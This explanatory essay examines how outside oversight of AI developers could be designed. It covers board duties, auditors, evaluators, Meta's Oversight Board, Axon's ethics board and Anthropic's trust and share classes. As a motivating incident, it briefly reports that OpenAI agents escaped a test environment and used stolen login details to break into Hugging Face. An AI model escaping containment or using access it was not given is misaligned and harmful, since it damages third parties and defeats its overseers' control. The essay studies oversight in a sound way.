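# Outside oversight of AI developers: how to design it and how to introduce it

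## What outside oversight means and why developers are asked to accept it

Outside oversight of an AI developer means that people or organisations other than its employees check how it builds, tests and releases its models. A developer here is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, that trains and releases advanced general-purpose AI models. Outside overseers include auditors, evaluators who test models, trustees and directors with no executive job. A standing group of overseers with a written mandate is an oversight body.

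Other industries have long had such checks. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) points out that Boeing would not decide alone whether a plane with a structural fault may fly, and that public companies do not sign off on their own audits, while AI developers still decide what counts as passing a safety test.

Demands for change grew in 2026. The Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that in July OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped a test environment and used stolen login details to break into Hugging Face, a hub for AI development. In September Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Later that month, NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports, six companies signed a White House document pledging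 to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". That pledge is voluntary, but Illinois will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits and publish summaries from January 2028, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

### How a company is governed

Shareholders own a company and elect its board of directors. The board holds legal power over the company and can appoint or dismiss the chief executive. Executives run the business day to day and hire everyone else. Shareholders who dislike a decision can vote for different directors or sell their shares, but they cannot give the executives orders.

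Many large American companies are formed under Delaware law. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* explains that directors owe the company and its shareholders two legal duties. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the company and not for themselves, and the duty of care requires them to inform themselves before they decide. Under the business judgment rule, a judge will not second-guess a decision, even if it turned out badly, as long as most directors had no conflicting interest and the board acted carefully and in good faith. For a breach of the duty of care, courts usually step in only if the board was grossly negligent. A board that approved a risky model after a proper briefing would therefore have little to fear from its shareholders in court.

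The law also lets directors of a conventional Delaware company consider other people's interests only as far as doing so benefits shareholders financially, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). Stavros Gadinis, a law professor quoted in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, gives the sale of Twitter as an example. Even if its directors had thought Elon Musk was the wrong owner for a public forum, his offer was so high that refusing it would have breached their duties.

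A public benefit corporation is a type of company meant to loosen that constraint, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have adopted this form. It is still run for profit, but the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires its directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in the company's charter.

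The statute gives those affected people very little they can enforce, because directors owe them no duty and only shareholders can sue over how directors balance the interests involved. To sue, shareholders must hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. For a company worth $1.5 trillion, listing would lower that threshold from $30 billion to $2 million. The company must report on its public benefit at least every two years, but only to shareholders. It can choose whether to publish the report or seek outside certification.

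A Delaware court first ruled on the duties of public benefit corporation directors in July 2026. It dismissed claims over a financing deal that would raise two investors' combined stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, 2026) concludes that a board should have wide protection if it is informed, has no conflict of interest and acts with a rational purpose. So directors have much the same legal protection whether or not they put safety ahead of profit.

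### The information gap and the conflict of interest

The argument for outside oversight starts from the fact that the developer knows more than outsiders do. It has the training records, the unreleased models, the failed tests and the staff who can interpret them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) observes that most outside assessments rely on public information and public products, which can't show whether a company softened or withheld a bad result. Inviting outsiders in narrows this gap but doesn't close it. After the Hugging Face break-in, researchers from two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, went to OpenAI to investigate. The visit was planned for two days but grew to six over three trips. The researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last trip, after they had pointed out gaps in the data, according to Reuters' *Behind AI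 industry's call for independent reviews*.

A board can be in the same position as the public. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) describes how warnings travelled inside OpenAI at that time. One team measured dangerous capabilities and reported to an advisory group, which decided what to send up to the leadership and the board. The chief executive controlled who sat on both the team and the advisory group, so the directors learned about risks from people picked by the executive they were supposed to check.

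The developer also gains from releasing early, because a new model brings in revenue and customers that a late one would lose to a rival. Brundage and colleagues describe a structural conflict of interest in which the company racing for market position also judges when its own system is too dangerous to release, and its safety staff come under pressure to narrow their tests or sign off too soon. Competition can also weaken a developer's stated intentions. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge not to train or deploy models until adequate safeguards were in place. Its chief scientist said unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* reports.

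Most of the harm from a failure would fall on people other than the developer and its shareholders, who can lose only what they invested. Anthropic warned in its share prospectus that advanced AI "could pose catastrophic or existential risks to society" and gave no assurance that its efforts to reduce them would succeed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). Investors who read that warning can decide not to invest, but everyone else bears the risk without having been asked.

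That leaves the employees, who know the most, but many hold shares and all can lose their jobs. In 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had made departing staff promise not to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was embarrassed by the provision and that the company had removed it, according to Engadget's *AI workers demand stronger whistleblower protections in open letter*. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom had helped to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). One of the three, Tomek Korbak, said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that doing so was his job. OpenAI replied that all three had broken clear rules on sensitive information, and denied that the dismissals were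 related to raising safety concerns, in a statement printed in full in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, because the evidence is inside OpenAI.

The argument holds even if executives are honest. With the same incentives and private information, they would still be poor judges of their own conduct, and the public would still be unable to check their judgment.

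### Four meanings of "independent"

People who call an overseer independent may mean any of four things. An external overseer belongs to a separate organisation and holds no position in the developer's structure. A non-employee overseer has no job at the developer. A financially disinterested overseer has no shares, options, pay or other gain that depends on the developer's success or on the overseer's findings. An overseer who is independent in judgement bases conclusions on the evidence and states them whether or not the developer will like them.

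An independent director who is paid partly in shares is not an employee. But they are not external, because they sit on the developer's board, and they are not financially disinterested, because they gain when the share price rises. Delaware law is more lenient. Owning shares in a public benefit corporation does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest when they balance profit against the public interest, so a court can treat a director as disinterested even if they stand to gain a lot from the next release.

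An auditor that the developer chooses and pays may lose income by reporting harsh findings, because the developer can hire a different firm next year. This is true even if the auditor is external, employs its own staff and owns no shares in the developer. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose such relationships, work on standard terms so that companies cannot shop for a lenient firm, and observe a waiting period before moving between audit and industry jobs. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

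An evaluator that needs a developer to let it in again has a reason to be tactful, even if it has no owners to profit from a favourable report. METR and Redwood, both nonprofits, stood by their findings on the Hugging Face break-in and praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave them. But according to Reuters, they also acknowledged that they did not want to deter developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this concern had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

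Independent judgement can also exist without the other three properties. In 2024, 13 people signed a public letter asking for protection for AI whistleblowers, and some of them still worked for the companies they were criticising. Anyone appointing an overseer can check employment, affiliation and shareholdings on paper, but judgement is harder to check in advance. It shows mainly in how the overseer handles a finding the developer would prefer not to see published.

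### The kinds of overseer

The table sets out the usual arrangement for each kind of overseer. Individual bodies depart from it.

| Kind of overseer | Who appoints it | Who pays it | What it sees | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory panel | The developer | The developer | What the developer chooses to show | Nothing |
| Board committee | The board, from among its directors | The developer, often partly in shares | Management's reports, and whatever else the directors request | Whatever the board has delegated, which can include stopping a release |
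| Trust | The founders at first, then whoever the trust's rules name | Usually the developer | What its agreement with the developer grants | The election or removal of some directors, but not daily decisions |
| External auditor | Usually the developer | Usually the developer | Records, systems and staff that bear on the stated criteria | Nothing directly; it can refuse a clean conclusion |
| Embedded evaluator | The developer, by agreement with the evaluator's organisation | No settled practice | Internal models, code, records and staff, within agreed limits | Nothing directly; it can publish, often after redaction |
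| Public authority | The government | Taxpayers, or a levy on the industry | What a statute or an agreement opens to it | What the statute provides, such as documents, fines or a halt |

Access and power tend to belong to different overseers. An embedded evaluator may be able to read source code but not delay a release, while trustees who can replace directors may depend on others to tell them what a model can do. A single body can also fit several categories, as Meta's Oversight Board does. The board reviews the company's decisions about posts on its social media platforms. Its rulings on individual cases bind Meta, but its wider recommendations do not. One of the board's first members explains in Just Security that Meta is the only contributor to the trust that funds the board and chose many of the first members, though the board now recruits its own.

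*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that most developers had documented no independent oversight of safety decisions, and that only OpenAI and the Korean company Naver scored above 25% for having a board risk committee responsible for AI safety. Reuters' *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic has since set up a safety and risk committee on its board.

### The case against

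Outsiders understand the models less well than the people who built them. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that the METR and Redwood team had so much material that it handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement the team rated significantly worse than that of human researchers. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) argues for an alternative, an internal audit team that could check models, systems and governance continuously as they change. Such a team would know more, but if its members are employees, they face the same pressures as their colleagues. Brundage and colleagues cite tests in which British and American government institutes found safety problems that developers fixed before release. Outsiders' weaker understanding of the models counts more against short visits than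 against outside review in general.

Anthropic and OpenAI worry that evaluators could leak trade secrets to rivals. Reuters reported in October 2026 that the safeguards under discussion included having company staff watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two developers at the same time. The worry is reasonable, though companies already share secrets with financial auditors and with the security testers they hire to attack their systems. A ban on working at two developers at once would have a drawback, because an evaluator who has seen several companies can tell when one of them is falling behind. The same information can be both a trade secret and evidence of risk, so some disputes over confidentiality will also be disputes over safety.

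Caputo, who favours more independent safety teams, concedes that they slow decisions and take resources from work on AI's potential benefits. These drawbacks are more serious when only some developers accept oversight, because they affect the careful developers and not the rest. That seems to support overseeing every developer more than it supports overseeing none.

The objection about legitimacy is harder to dismiss. Trustees and evaluators don't answer to voters, yet a trust that elects directors has real power over a company whose products reach many people. Executives and founders are also unelected, and Anthropic's seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on certain matters, but replacing one small unelected group with another does not make the arrangement democratic. Caputo himself thinks oversight by an accountable government would be better. The problem grows with the overseer's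 power, because a panel that only advises needs much less of a mandate than one that can stop a release.

False reassurance seems to be the most serious of these objections, because weak oversight makes it worse. The science of testing AI is immature. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood, told NPR that it is very hard to ensure test results mean much outside the settings where the tests took place. Results also go out of date, since a developer may change a model within days of an assessment. And the developer may have chosen what the assessor saw. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports such an objection to the embedded evaluators OpenAI announced in November 2026. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of them could read the company's internal messages and that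 only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. A developer can cite such a review as proof of safety when the danger lies in something nobody examined. An overseer can limit the damage by saying publicly what it could not check. Apollo Research, one of the four evaluators, has committed to doing so, and thezvi quotes the commitment in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

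## Deciding what the body does and which of its decisions bind

Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, break the design into five choices: the board's responsibilities, its legal structure, its members, how it makes decisions and whether they bind the company, and the resources it needs. They think most of a board's value depends on its members. But members can only use the powers they have, so it makes sense for a developer to settle the board's responsibilities and decision rules before choosing its members or budget.

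### What the body could be responsible for

The body could advise the board of directors on strategy, such as research priorities, military partnerships or new investors. Many directors work part-time and, like OpenAI's in 2024, rely on management for information, so they need an adviser who doesn't report to management. The body can't make them act on its advice, though, and Schuett and colleagues expect advice to reduce risk less where directors care mainly about profit or prestige.

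Overseeing model releases and research publications would bring the body closer to the decisions that cause harm. It could write general rules, such as giving a new model to a few users first, or it could review each model and each risky paper, which takes technical skill and a lot of time. The ethics board of Axon, the company that makes Taser stun guns, held two formal meetings a year, and a body that met so rarely would miss most of a large AI developer's releases. A mandate limited to public releases would also miss damage done by models still in testing, such as when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face.

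Members could also help assess particular risks by looking for hazards the company has missed, trying to bypass a model's safety filter or commissioning outside tests. An extra check is worth having when the possible harm is catastrophic, but the company's own teams may become less thorough if they expect the body to catch their mistakes. A broader review of risk practices could show whether the company follows its own policies and whether those policies work. Such a review adds less where the company already has an internal audit team, and Schuett and colleagues warn that most members would lack the expertise for it and that a part-time body might lack the time.

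Many AI companies publish ethical principles that are too vague to settle a real case. An oversight body could interpret them. For example, it could decide whether releasing a model that is easy to misuse fits Google's principle "be socially beneficial". This would give outsiders a say in many decisions at once, and because the principles are public, other people can hold the company to them. But the company wrote the principles and can usually rewrite them, and if they exist mainly for publicity, a body that interprets them makes that publicity more convincing.

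Employees who find a serious flaw need somewhere to report it. A body independent of management could receive their reports, keep sensitive details confidential and pass the substance to the directors. Schuett and colleagues find this role very promising but warn that it could easily make things worse. At least one member of the body needs experience with such reports. Staff have to know about the body, trust it and have a written promise that talking to it doesn't breach their duty of confidentiality. A clear rule of this kind might have prevented OpenAI's dispute with Korbak over his contact with METR.

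A small body can't do all of this well. Overseeing releases and reviewing risk practices fit together because the reviews provide evidence for release decisions. Strategic advice fits less easily with either, since members who helped plan a product may find it hard to judge it later.

### The scale of powers

From weakest to strongest, an oversight body can have the power to advise, inspect, publish, require a reasoned reply by a deadline, delay a decision, veto it, or remove directors. Requiring a reply is the basis of "comply or explain", a rule that a company must follow a recommendation or publish its reasons for not doing so. The table has suggestions for what the body's charter should say about each power.

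| Power | Trigger | Deadline | Quorum and vote | Appeal or emergency exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | A listed type of decision, or the body's own choice | Papers reach members a fixed number of days before the decision | Half the members present; simple majority, with dissents on record | No appeal, as the developer may decline; the chair can advise alone in an emergency |
| Inspect | A member's request, or any serious incident | The developer hands over material within days | No quorum; one or two members can ask | A neutral person settles claims of legal privilege or secrecy |
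| Publish | The end of a review | A date after which the body need not wait for the developer's comments | Half the members present; simple majority | A short delay while the developer fixes a security flaw |
| Require a reply | A written recommendation | Before the decision takes effect | Half the members present; simple majority | Only the body can grant an extension |
| Delay | A failed test, missing evidence or a serious incident | Ends after a few days unless the full body renews it | Two members can start it | The developer can still ship urgent security fixes |
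| Veto | Breach of a stated threshold | A decision within days of receiving full evidence | A majority of all members, present or not | Appeal on the facts to a separate panel |
| Remove directors | Listed failings, such as defying a veto | A notice period, and a date for naming a replacement | Two-thirds of all members | A hearing for the director; a temporary replacement if the board would lose its quorum |

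Voting rules can decide the outcome. Under the bylaws of Meta's Oversight Board (2025), a quorum is more than half the members, and a majority of those present carries a vote. On a nine-member body with the same rules, three members could carry a vote at a meeting of five. Three votes may be enough to issue advice, but they are a weak basis for blocking a product. Requiring five votes regardless of attendance fixes this, but then every absence helps the developer. Schuett and colleagues warn that high thresholds can bias a body towards inaction. Letting two members impose a short delay gives the others time to gather.

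The charter must also specify what happens if the body misses its deadline. If the developer may then release the product, it gains by handing over evidence late. If it must keep waiting, the body can stall the product without giving reasons. A fair compromise is to start the review period only when the developer has delivered a listed set of test results, and to allow the release if the body hasn't decided by the deadline.

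Either side may face an emergency. The body may need to stop something within hours, which it can't do if only the developer can call a meeting. The developer may need to release a security fix at once. Emergency exceptions should be narrow and expire on their own, or the developer will be tempted to call every launch urgent.

A company can ignore even a veto, and the worst legal consequence, as Schuett and colleagues point out, is liability for breach of contract. The contract therefore has to name a serious remedy, because a rich developer may accept a small penalty to release on time. Schuett and colleagues also suggest letting the directors override a decision by the same majority that the body reached. If two-thirds of the body's members vote for a veto, two-thirds of the directors would have to vote against it. Requiring the developer to publish any override would discourage the directors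 from using this power casually.

Schuett and colleagues expect many companies to oppose a body this powerful, and note that the law may limit how much power a company can transfer. OpenAI has nevertheless given a safety committee power over releases. A veto is worth the trouble for the few decisions the developer could not reverse. For the rest, requiring the developer to reply publicly to the body before the decision takes effect provides much of the benefit of a veto and is easier to agree on.

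### From a finding to a consequence

When an overseer finds a problem, the body should record the evidence, how serious the problem is, and which executive must deal with it. The developer then has a fixed number of days to accept the finding, dispute the facts, or accept the facts and refuse to act. If it accepts the finding, it sets a date for the repair. Someone who didn't make the repair then checks it with new tests as well as the original ones, because the developer could adjust the model to pass the original tests without fixing the problem.

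A good re-check measures how much has changed. Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) describes how Meta followed the board's guidance on telling users when Meta removes their posts after a government complaint. Over a year, notification rates rose by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram. These figures are more informative than simply reporting the guidance as "implemented", although Meta was measuring its own changes.

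If the developer misses a deadline, refuses without a good reason or fails the re-check, the body should send the finding to the board of directors. If the directors don't act, the body should send it to a regulator with authority over the matter. The body needs advance written permission to share confidential evidence, because its contract may otherwise forbid it from warning the regulator.

Getting a court to act may take much more. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin describes a draft federal law that Anthropic circulated. To halt a model's training, the US Commerce Secretary would have to approve the case personally and show a federal court that the risk was imminent. The government would also have to explain how and when the model could cause catastrophic harm, and prove that nothing less restrictive would work. The order would expire after 45 days. Wiblin objects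 that this would make a dangerous developer extremely hard to stop. Under such a law, a dated record of warnings, refusals and failed repairs would be valuable evidence that milder measures had not worked.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Schuett and colleagues knew of only one ethics board that could make binding decisions, Meta's Oversight Board. It began work in 2020 and now has 20 members from around the world (Oversight Board, 2026). Its charter (2023) lets it request information from Meta, interpret the company's content rules, order Meta to allow or remove a post, uphold or reverse labels such as warning screens, and explain its decisions publicly. Its only other power is to give advice.

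Users who have exhausted Meta's own appeals can bring a case to the board, and so can Meta. A committee of members chooses which cases to hear. A panel of five, including at least one member from the region concerned, aims to decide within 90 days. A majority of the full board can send the panel's draft decision to a new panel. Meta then has seven days to carry out the ruling unless doing so could break the law. It must also look for identical posts in a similar context and act on them if it has the technical capacity. Urgent cases take at most 30 days and need no vote of the full board, but the co-chairs need Meta's consent to speed up a case unless Meta referred it as urgent.

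An oversight body can change a company's decision just by selecting the case for review. The Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* page describes a separate, shorter kind of ruling for cases in which Meta reverses its decision after the board has selected the post.

When the board recommends a change to Meta's rules, Meta only has to reply publicly within 60 days. Meta can refuse a request for information if it decides that the board doesn't reasonably need it, and the bylaws exclude WhatsApp and Messenger from the board's jurisdiction. Meta can amend the article on its own duties after consulting the board, but it can't remove an authority it has already granted the board unless two-thirds of the members and the trustees agree.

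The effect of the board's lack of power over the rules became clear in January 2025, when Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, began to dismantle the company's US fact-checking operations and relaxed its rules on topics such as immigration and gender identity. The board had no input, according to Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta's Oversight Board to resign in protest*, and a coalition of more than 250 campaigners, researchers and fact-checkers called on its members to quit. The members stayed, and in April the board criticised Meta for acting "hastily" and made 17 recommendations related to the changes, as The Star's *Meta's oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025) reports.

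*What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, by board members Yoshino and Lemos (2026), counts more than 200 binding decisions so far. Meta had answered 326 recommendations by the end of 2025, but it is harder to say how many it has carried out. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts the share at 80%, but that includes recommendations Meta has only agreed to explore. The Oversight Board's annual report for 2024 gives 74% of 317, including work in progress and work that Meta says it already does. Both figures therefore overstate how much Meta has changed because of the board. Some changes are easy to see, such as Meta's labelling of content that people made or altered with AI, which began after the board's recommendations.

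The trust that holds Meta's money funds a separate company, which employs the staff and contracts with the members. Meta chooses the trustees, but they can't remove a member because of a decision about content. The bylaws required Meta to provide at least six years' funding in advance, and it can't take the money back.

That protected the money already in the trust, but Meta could still decide how much to add. In 2024 it promised at least $30 million a year for three years. In 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Meta had cut the funding significantly, planned further cuts in 2027 and 2028, and might then stop paying. Staff were expecting layoffs, and Meta was referring fewer cases. In May 2026 the board announced another $13 million to secure its operations through 2028, according to CNA's *Meta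 commits $13 million in additional funding for oversight board until 2028*. That is about five months of funding at the rate promised in 2024.

Carozza, a co-chair of the board, writes in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that Meta has also renewed its commitment to refer difficult cases and answer recommendations. Working with other companies could make the board less dependent on Meta. The board has taken steps towards this, but Meta had so far declined to proceed, GigaLaw's *Meta's Oversight Board Considering Changes Based on AI* reported in April 2026. An AI developer that copies the trust should agree a formula for later payments at the start and promise several years' notice before it stops paying.

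*The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, a law journal article, argues that the board's decisions technically bind no one and that the board exists at Meta's whim. The funding dispute supports the second point. Yoshino and Lemos in effect dispute the first, saying that Meta has been under an obligation in all 200 of those cases, though they concede that the board is "far from perfect". Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work* reports that the board, in a five-year review in December 2025, admitted to frustrations but said it had won more transparency and accountability. A promise that a company keeps for years has some value even without legal force, but it is least reliable when keeping it would seriously hurt the company's interests.

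Yoshino and Lemos want AI developers to create similar bodies. At a minimum, they ask for irrevocable funding, global membership, fixed and staggered terms, removal only for cause, and a defined remit that can adapt as the company changes. The body would publish its reasoning and keep binding decisions distinct from advice, and the company would respond publicly to both. The body would judge the company by standards that the company can't change for convenience, such as international human rights law. *Tying Tech to the Mast* (Nossel, 2026), by another board member, also draws on the board's experience to assess what AI oversight would need. The Oversight Board then addressed developers directly in October, in *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026). These writers have first-hand experience of the work, but they also belong to an organisation that is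 looking for work beyond Meta.

That list is a good starting point, but AI developers make a different kind of decision. Meta can restore a post it wrongly removed, but a developer can't recall a model once it has published the files that let anyone run it. A 90-day review would also be far too slow for most releases. The events of January 2025 suggest that if a body could block a release but only advise on safety thresholds, a developer facing a veto could lower the threshold. The body's binding powers should therefore cover any change that weakens the standard it applies.

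### Axon's ethics board

Axon's AI ethics board could only advise, but the company followed some of its advice for a time. The Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) credits the board with helping to keep facial recognition out of Axon's products and persuading the company to withdraw a tool for collecting data from social media.

In spring 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against a small trial of drones armed with Tasers, which police would have used only where an officer might otherwise fire a gun. The members knew Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also set out the controls a trial would need and began a public report. On 2 June, soon after mass shootings in Buffalo and Uvalde, Axon announced a much larger plan to put armed drones in schools and other public places, which would be surrounded by cameras streaming live video.

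The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) reports that the board's chair, Barry Friedman, said he had begged Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, to consult the board before announcing the plan for the drones, as its operating principles required. Smith argued that the idea belonged in the public debate about school safety. Nine of the board's 12 members resigned on 6 June, and Axon halted the plan, according to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022). Later that year Axon announced a new advisory council, which comments on a limited number of products. Axon later bought a maker of military drones.

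The resignations seem to have influenced Axon more than the 8 to 4 vote did, but members can resign only once. Axon had a written duty to consult them, but they had no way to enforce it. A rule could have required Axon to wait 30 days after informing the board before announcing a product, and allowed members to publish their advice at once if it didn't. Members would then have had a way to respond without resigning.

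### One finding, three kinds of body

Suppose a developer plans to release a model on 15 June. Its safety policy requires the model to refuse at least 990 of 1,000 test requests for help with biological weapons. On 1 June an outside evaluator finds that it refuses only 960. The engineers expect a fix to take three weeks. A nine-member oversight body meets on 3 June and agrees that the release should wait.

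If the body can only advise, it sends its recommendation to the chief executive, who may well accept it. But a chief executive who thinks the test is too strict, or worries that a rival will launch first, can release the model on 15 June without breaking any agreement with the body. Unless members have a right to publish, the public may never hear about the 40 failures. The members can appeal to the directors or resign.

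Under comply or explain, the developer must reply, so the deadline matters. If it had 60 days, as Meta does, its reply would be due on 2 August, nearly seven weeks after the release. Suppose instead that the charter allows one week and forbids release until the reply is public. On 10 June the developer publishes a plan to give the model to 500 vetted companies on 15 June, monitor their requests, and open it to everyone once it passes the test. The body can publish its view of that plan, and customers and regulators can make up their own minds. But the body could not have stopped the developer from giving a poor excuse and releasing the model to everyone.

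If the body has a veto, the failed test puts the release on hold at once. On 3 June six of the nine members vote to block the model until it meets the threshold. The developer appeals on the facts, and a second evaluator finds that the first marked 10 proper refusals as failures. Correcting them raises the score to 970, which is still below the threshold, so the veto stands. If the first evaluator had made 30 such mistakes, the model would have passed and the developer could have kept its release date.

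The engineers finish the fix on 22 June. The evaluator tests the model again with the old requests and a fresh set, and the model passes both tests. The body lifts its veto on 26 June, and the model comes out 11 days late. The developer could have avoided the wait by lowering its threshold from 990 to 950, unless the charter required the body's consent for that change too.

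## Legal form, first option: a trust that elects directors

Meta's promise to obey its Oversight Board is only as strong as the remedy for breaking it. A share gives its holder firmer rights. A company's charter can create several classes of shares and set what each class may vote on, so a company can create a class used mainly to elect directors and issue it to people with no money in the company. The directors they elect have the full legal powers of a board.

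Anthropic set up such a trust, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, in 2023. The trust is meant to have five members and can now elect a majority of the company's directors. Anthropic (2026) states that the trustees hold no equity and are independent of the company's management and investors. Anthropic announced the trust as an experiment and said it was not yet ready to hold it out as an example to others.

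### How the trust works

In an ordinary trust, trustees manage property for particular people, who can go to court if the trustees neglect their interests. Anthropic's trust is a purpose trust, which under Delaware law can serve an aim instead of particular people. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, lawyers who helped design and draft the arrangement for Anthropic, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that its aim matches the company's own, to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

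The trust's main asset is its Class T stock, which carries the right to elect and remove certain directors. Anthropic reasoned that directors who answer only to shareholders will tend to put returns first, even in a public benefit corporation, which lets them weigh the public interest but gives them no incentive to do so. Directors have that incentive if the trust can remove them for ignoring the public interest.

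The trust could at first elect one of five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or as Anthropic raised set amounts of money. Anthropic phased in this power because it wanted time to correct mistakes in an untested design, and thought that a young company works best with few parties to satisfy. The charter set the last step for May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that the company had raised $7 billion in a single year by mid-2024. But directors elected by the trust first became a majority in April 2026, according to Infobae's *Los fundadores de Anthropic piden quedarse con el 50% del voto* (2026). The trust may therefore have been entitled to elect a majority long before then. A developer that copies the phased approach should use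 fixed dates, which don't depend on a decision by the board.

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees now choose their own successors, but must first consult the directors and the chief executive. Terms last one year, so that trustees regularly reconsider whether each colleague should stay.

Class T stock also entitles the trustees to advance notice of certain actions that could significantly change the company or its business. They can't veto those actions, but they can object, or replace directors if there is time. A separate agreement lets them request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. According to Morley and colleagues, Anthropic can refuse a request, for example to protect confidential customer information or to avoid an expense that clearly exceeds the benefit. The trustees' right to information is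 better than that of Meta's Oversight Board, but it depends on their knowing what to ask for.

### What the trust cannot do

The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit points out, because that power belongs to the directors. It doesn't run the company or set its strategy, and it has no vote on model releases. Trustees advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions about AI risks, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*, but the leaders don't have to take the advice.

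Suppose the trustees want to replace the chief executive and the founders don't. The board has seven seats, three filled by the founders and four by the trust. All four trust-elected directors would have to vote for the dismissal. If one refused, the trustees could replace that director, but the new one would still owe the company a duty to consider the evidence before deciding. If one of the trust's seats were empty, the vote would tie at three each and the chief executive would stay.

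The power to elect directors works slowly, so it suits a problem such as a board that neglects security year after year but is of little use against a release planned for next week. Anthropic designed it that way, expecting the trust to deal with long-range questions, such as whether the company's leaders have good reason to check future models for catastrophic risks, and to stay out of ordinary commercial decisions. A developer that also wants outsiders to be able to stop a release needs a second body that can delay or veto it.

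### The five classes of share

Anthropic published its registration statement, the document a company files before selling shares to the American public, on 26 October 2026. It sold shares at $83 each, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion, and they began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO*. The table draws on accounts of the filing by Financial Express and by thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

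| Class | Main holders | Financial stake | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other ordinary shareholders | Yes | One per share on general matters, 49.9% in total |
| F | Founder LLC, a company whose members are seven co-founders | None | 50.1% of the total on general matters |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects and removes a majority of directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | None | Certain limited matters |
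| N | Strategic partners such as Google and Amazon | Yes | None, except where the law requires |

Founder LLC holds a single Class F share, which keeps its 50.1% however many Class A shares Anthropic issues. Each founder has one vote on how to use it. A majority decides most questions, so four founders can determine the result, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes. If the founders can't form a majority, the share's votes generally follow the split among Class A holders, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*.

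The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that the founders own only about 10% of the company. But when at least four founders agree, the other shareholders can't outvote them on a general matter, which includes most shareholder proposals. Public shareholders could still decide a vote on which the founders were deadlocked, so a Los Angeles Times columnist slightly overstated the problem in complaining that they would have "zero voice" and would have to trust the founders to do right by humanity.

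Anthropic defends founder control by describing the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", in a passage quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. There is a reasonable argument for this. The trust chooses most directors but has no vote on other matters, so without founder control, investors interested only in returns could get their way on those matters. For example, founder control makes an unwanted takeover harder. But it protects the mission only as long as the founders put it first.

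The founders' share also helps elect the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. The proposal that Infobae described in September raised the number of seats reserved for founders from two to three. On a board of seven, that leaves the trust with the smallest possible majority.

Anthropic is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules because the trust can elect most of its board, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. Controlled companies can opt out of some of the exchange's rules on independent directors. Anthropic expects to use this exemption to include directors who are not independent on its nominating and corporate governance committee. All members of its audit and compensation committees are independent, as are a majority of its directors. It is a little odd that a trust created to make the board more independent also qualifies the company for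 this exemption, though the exemption doesn't affect the trust's right to choose directors.

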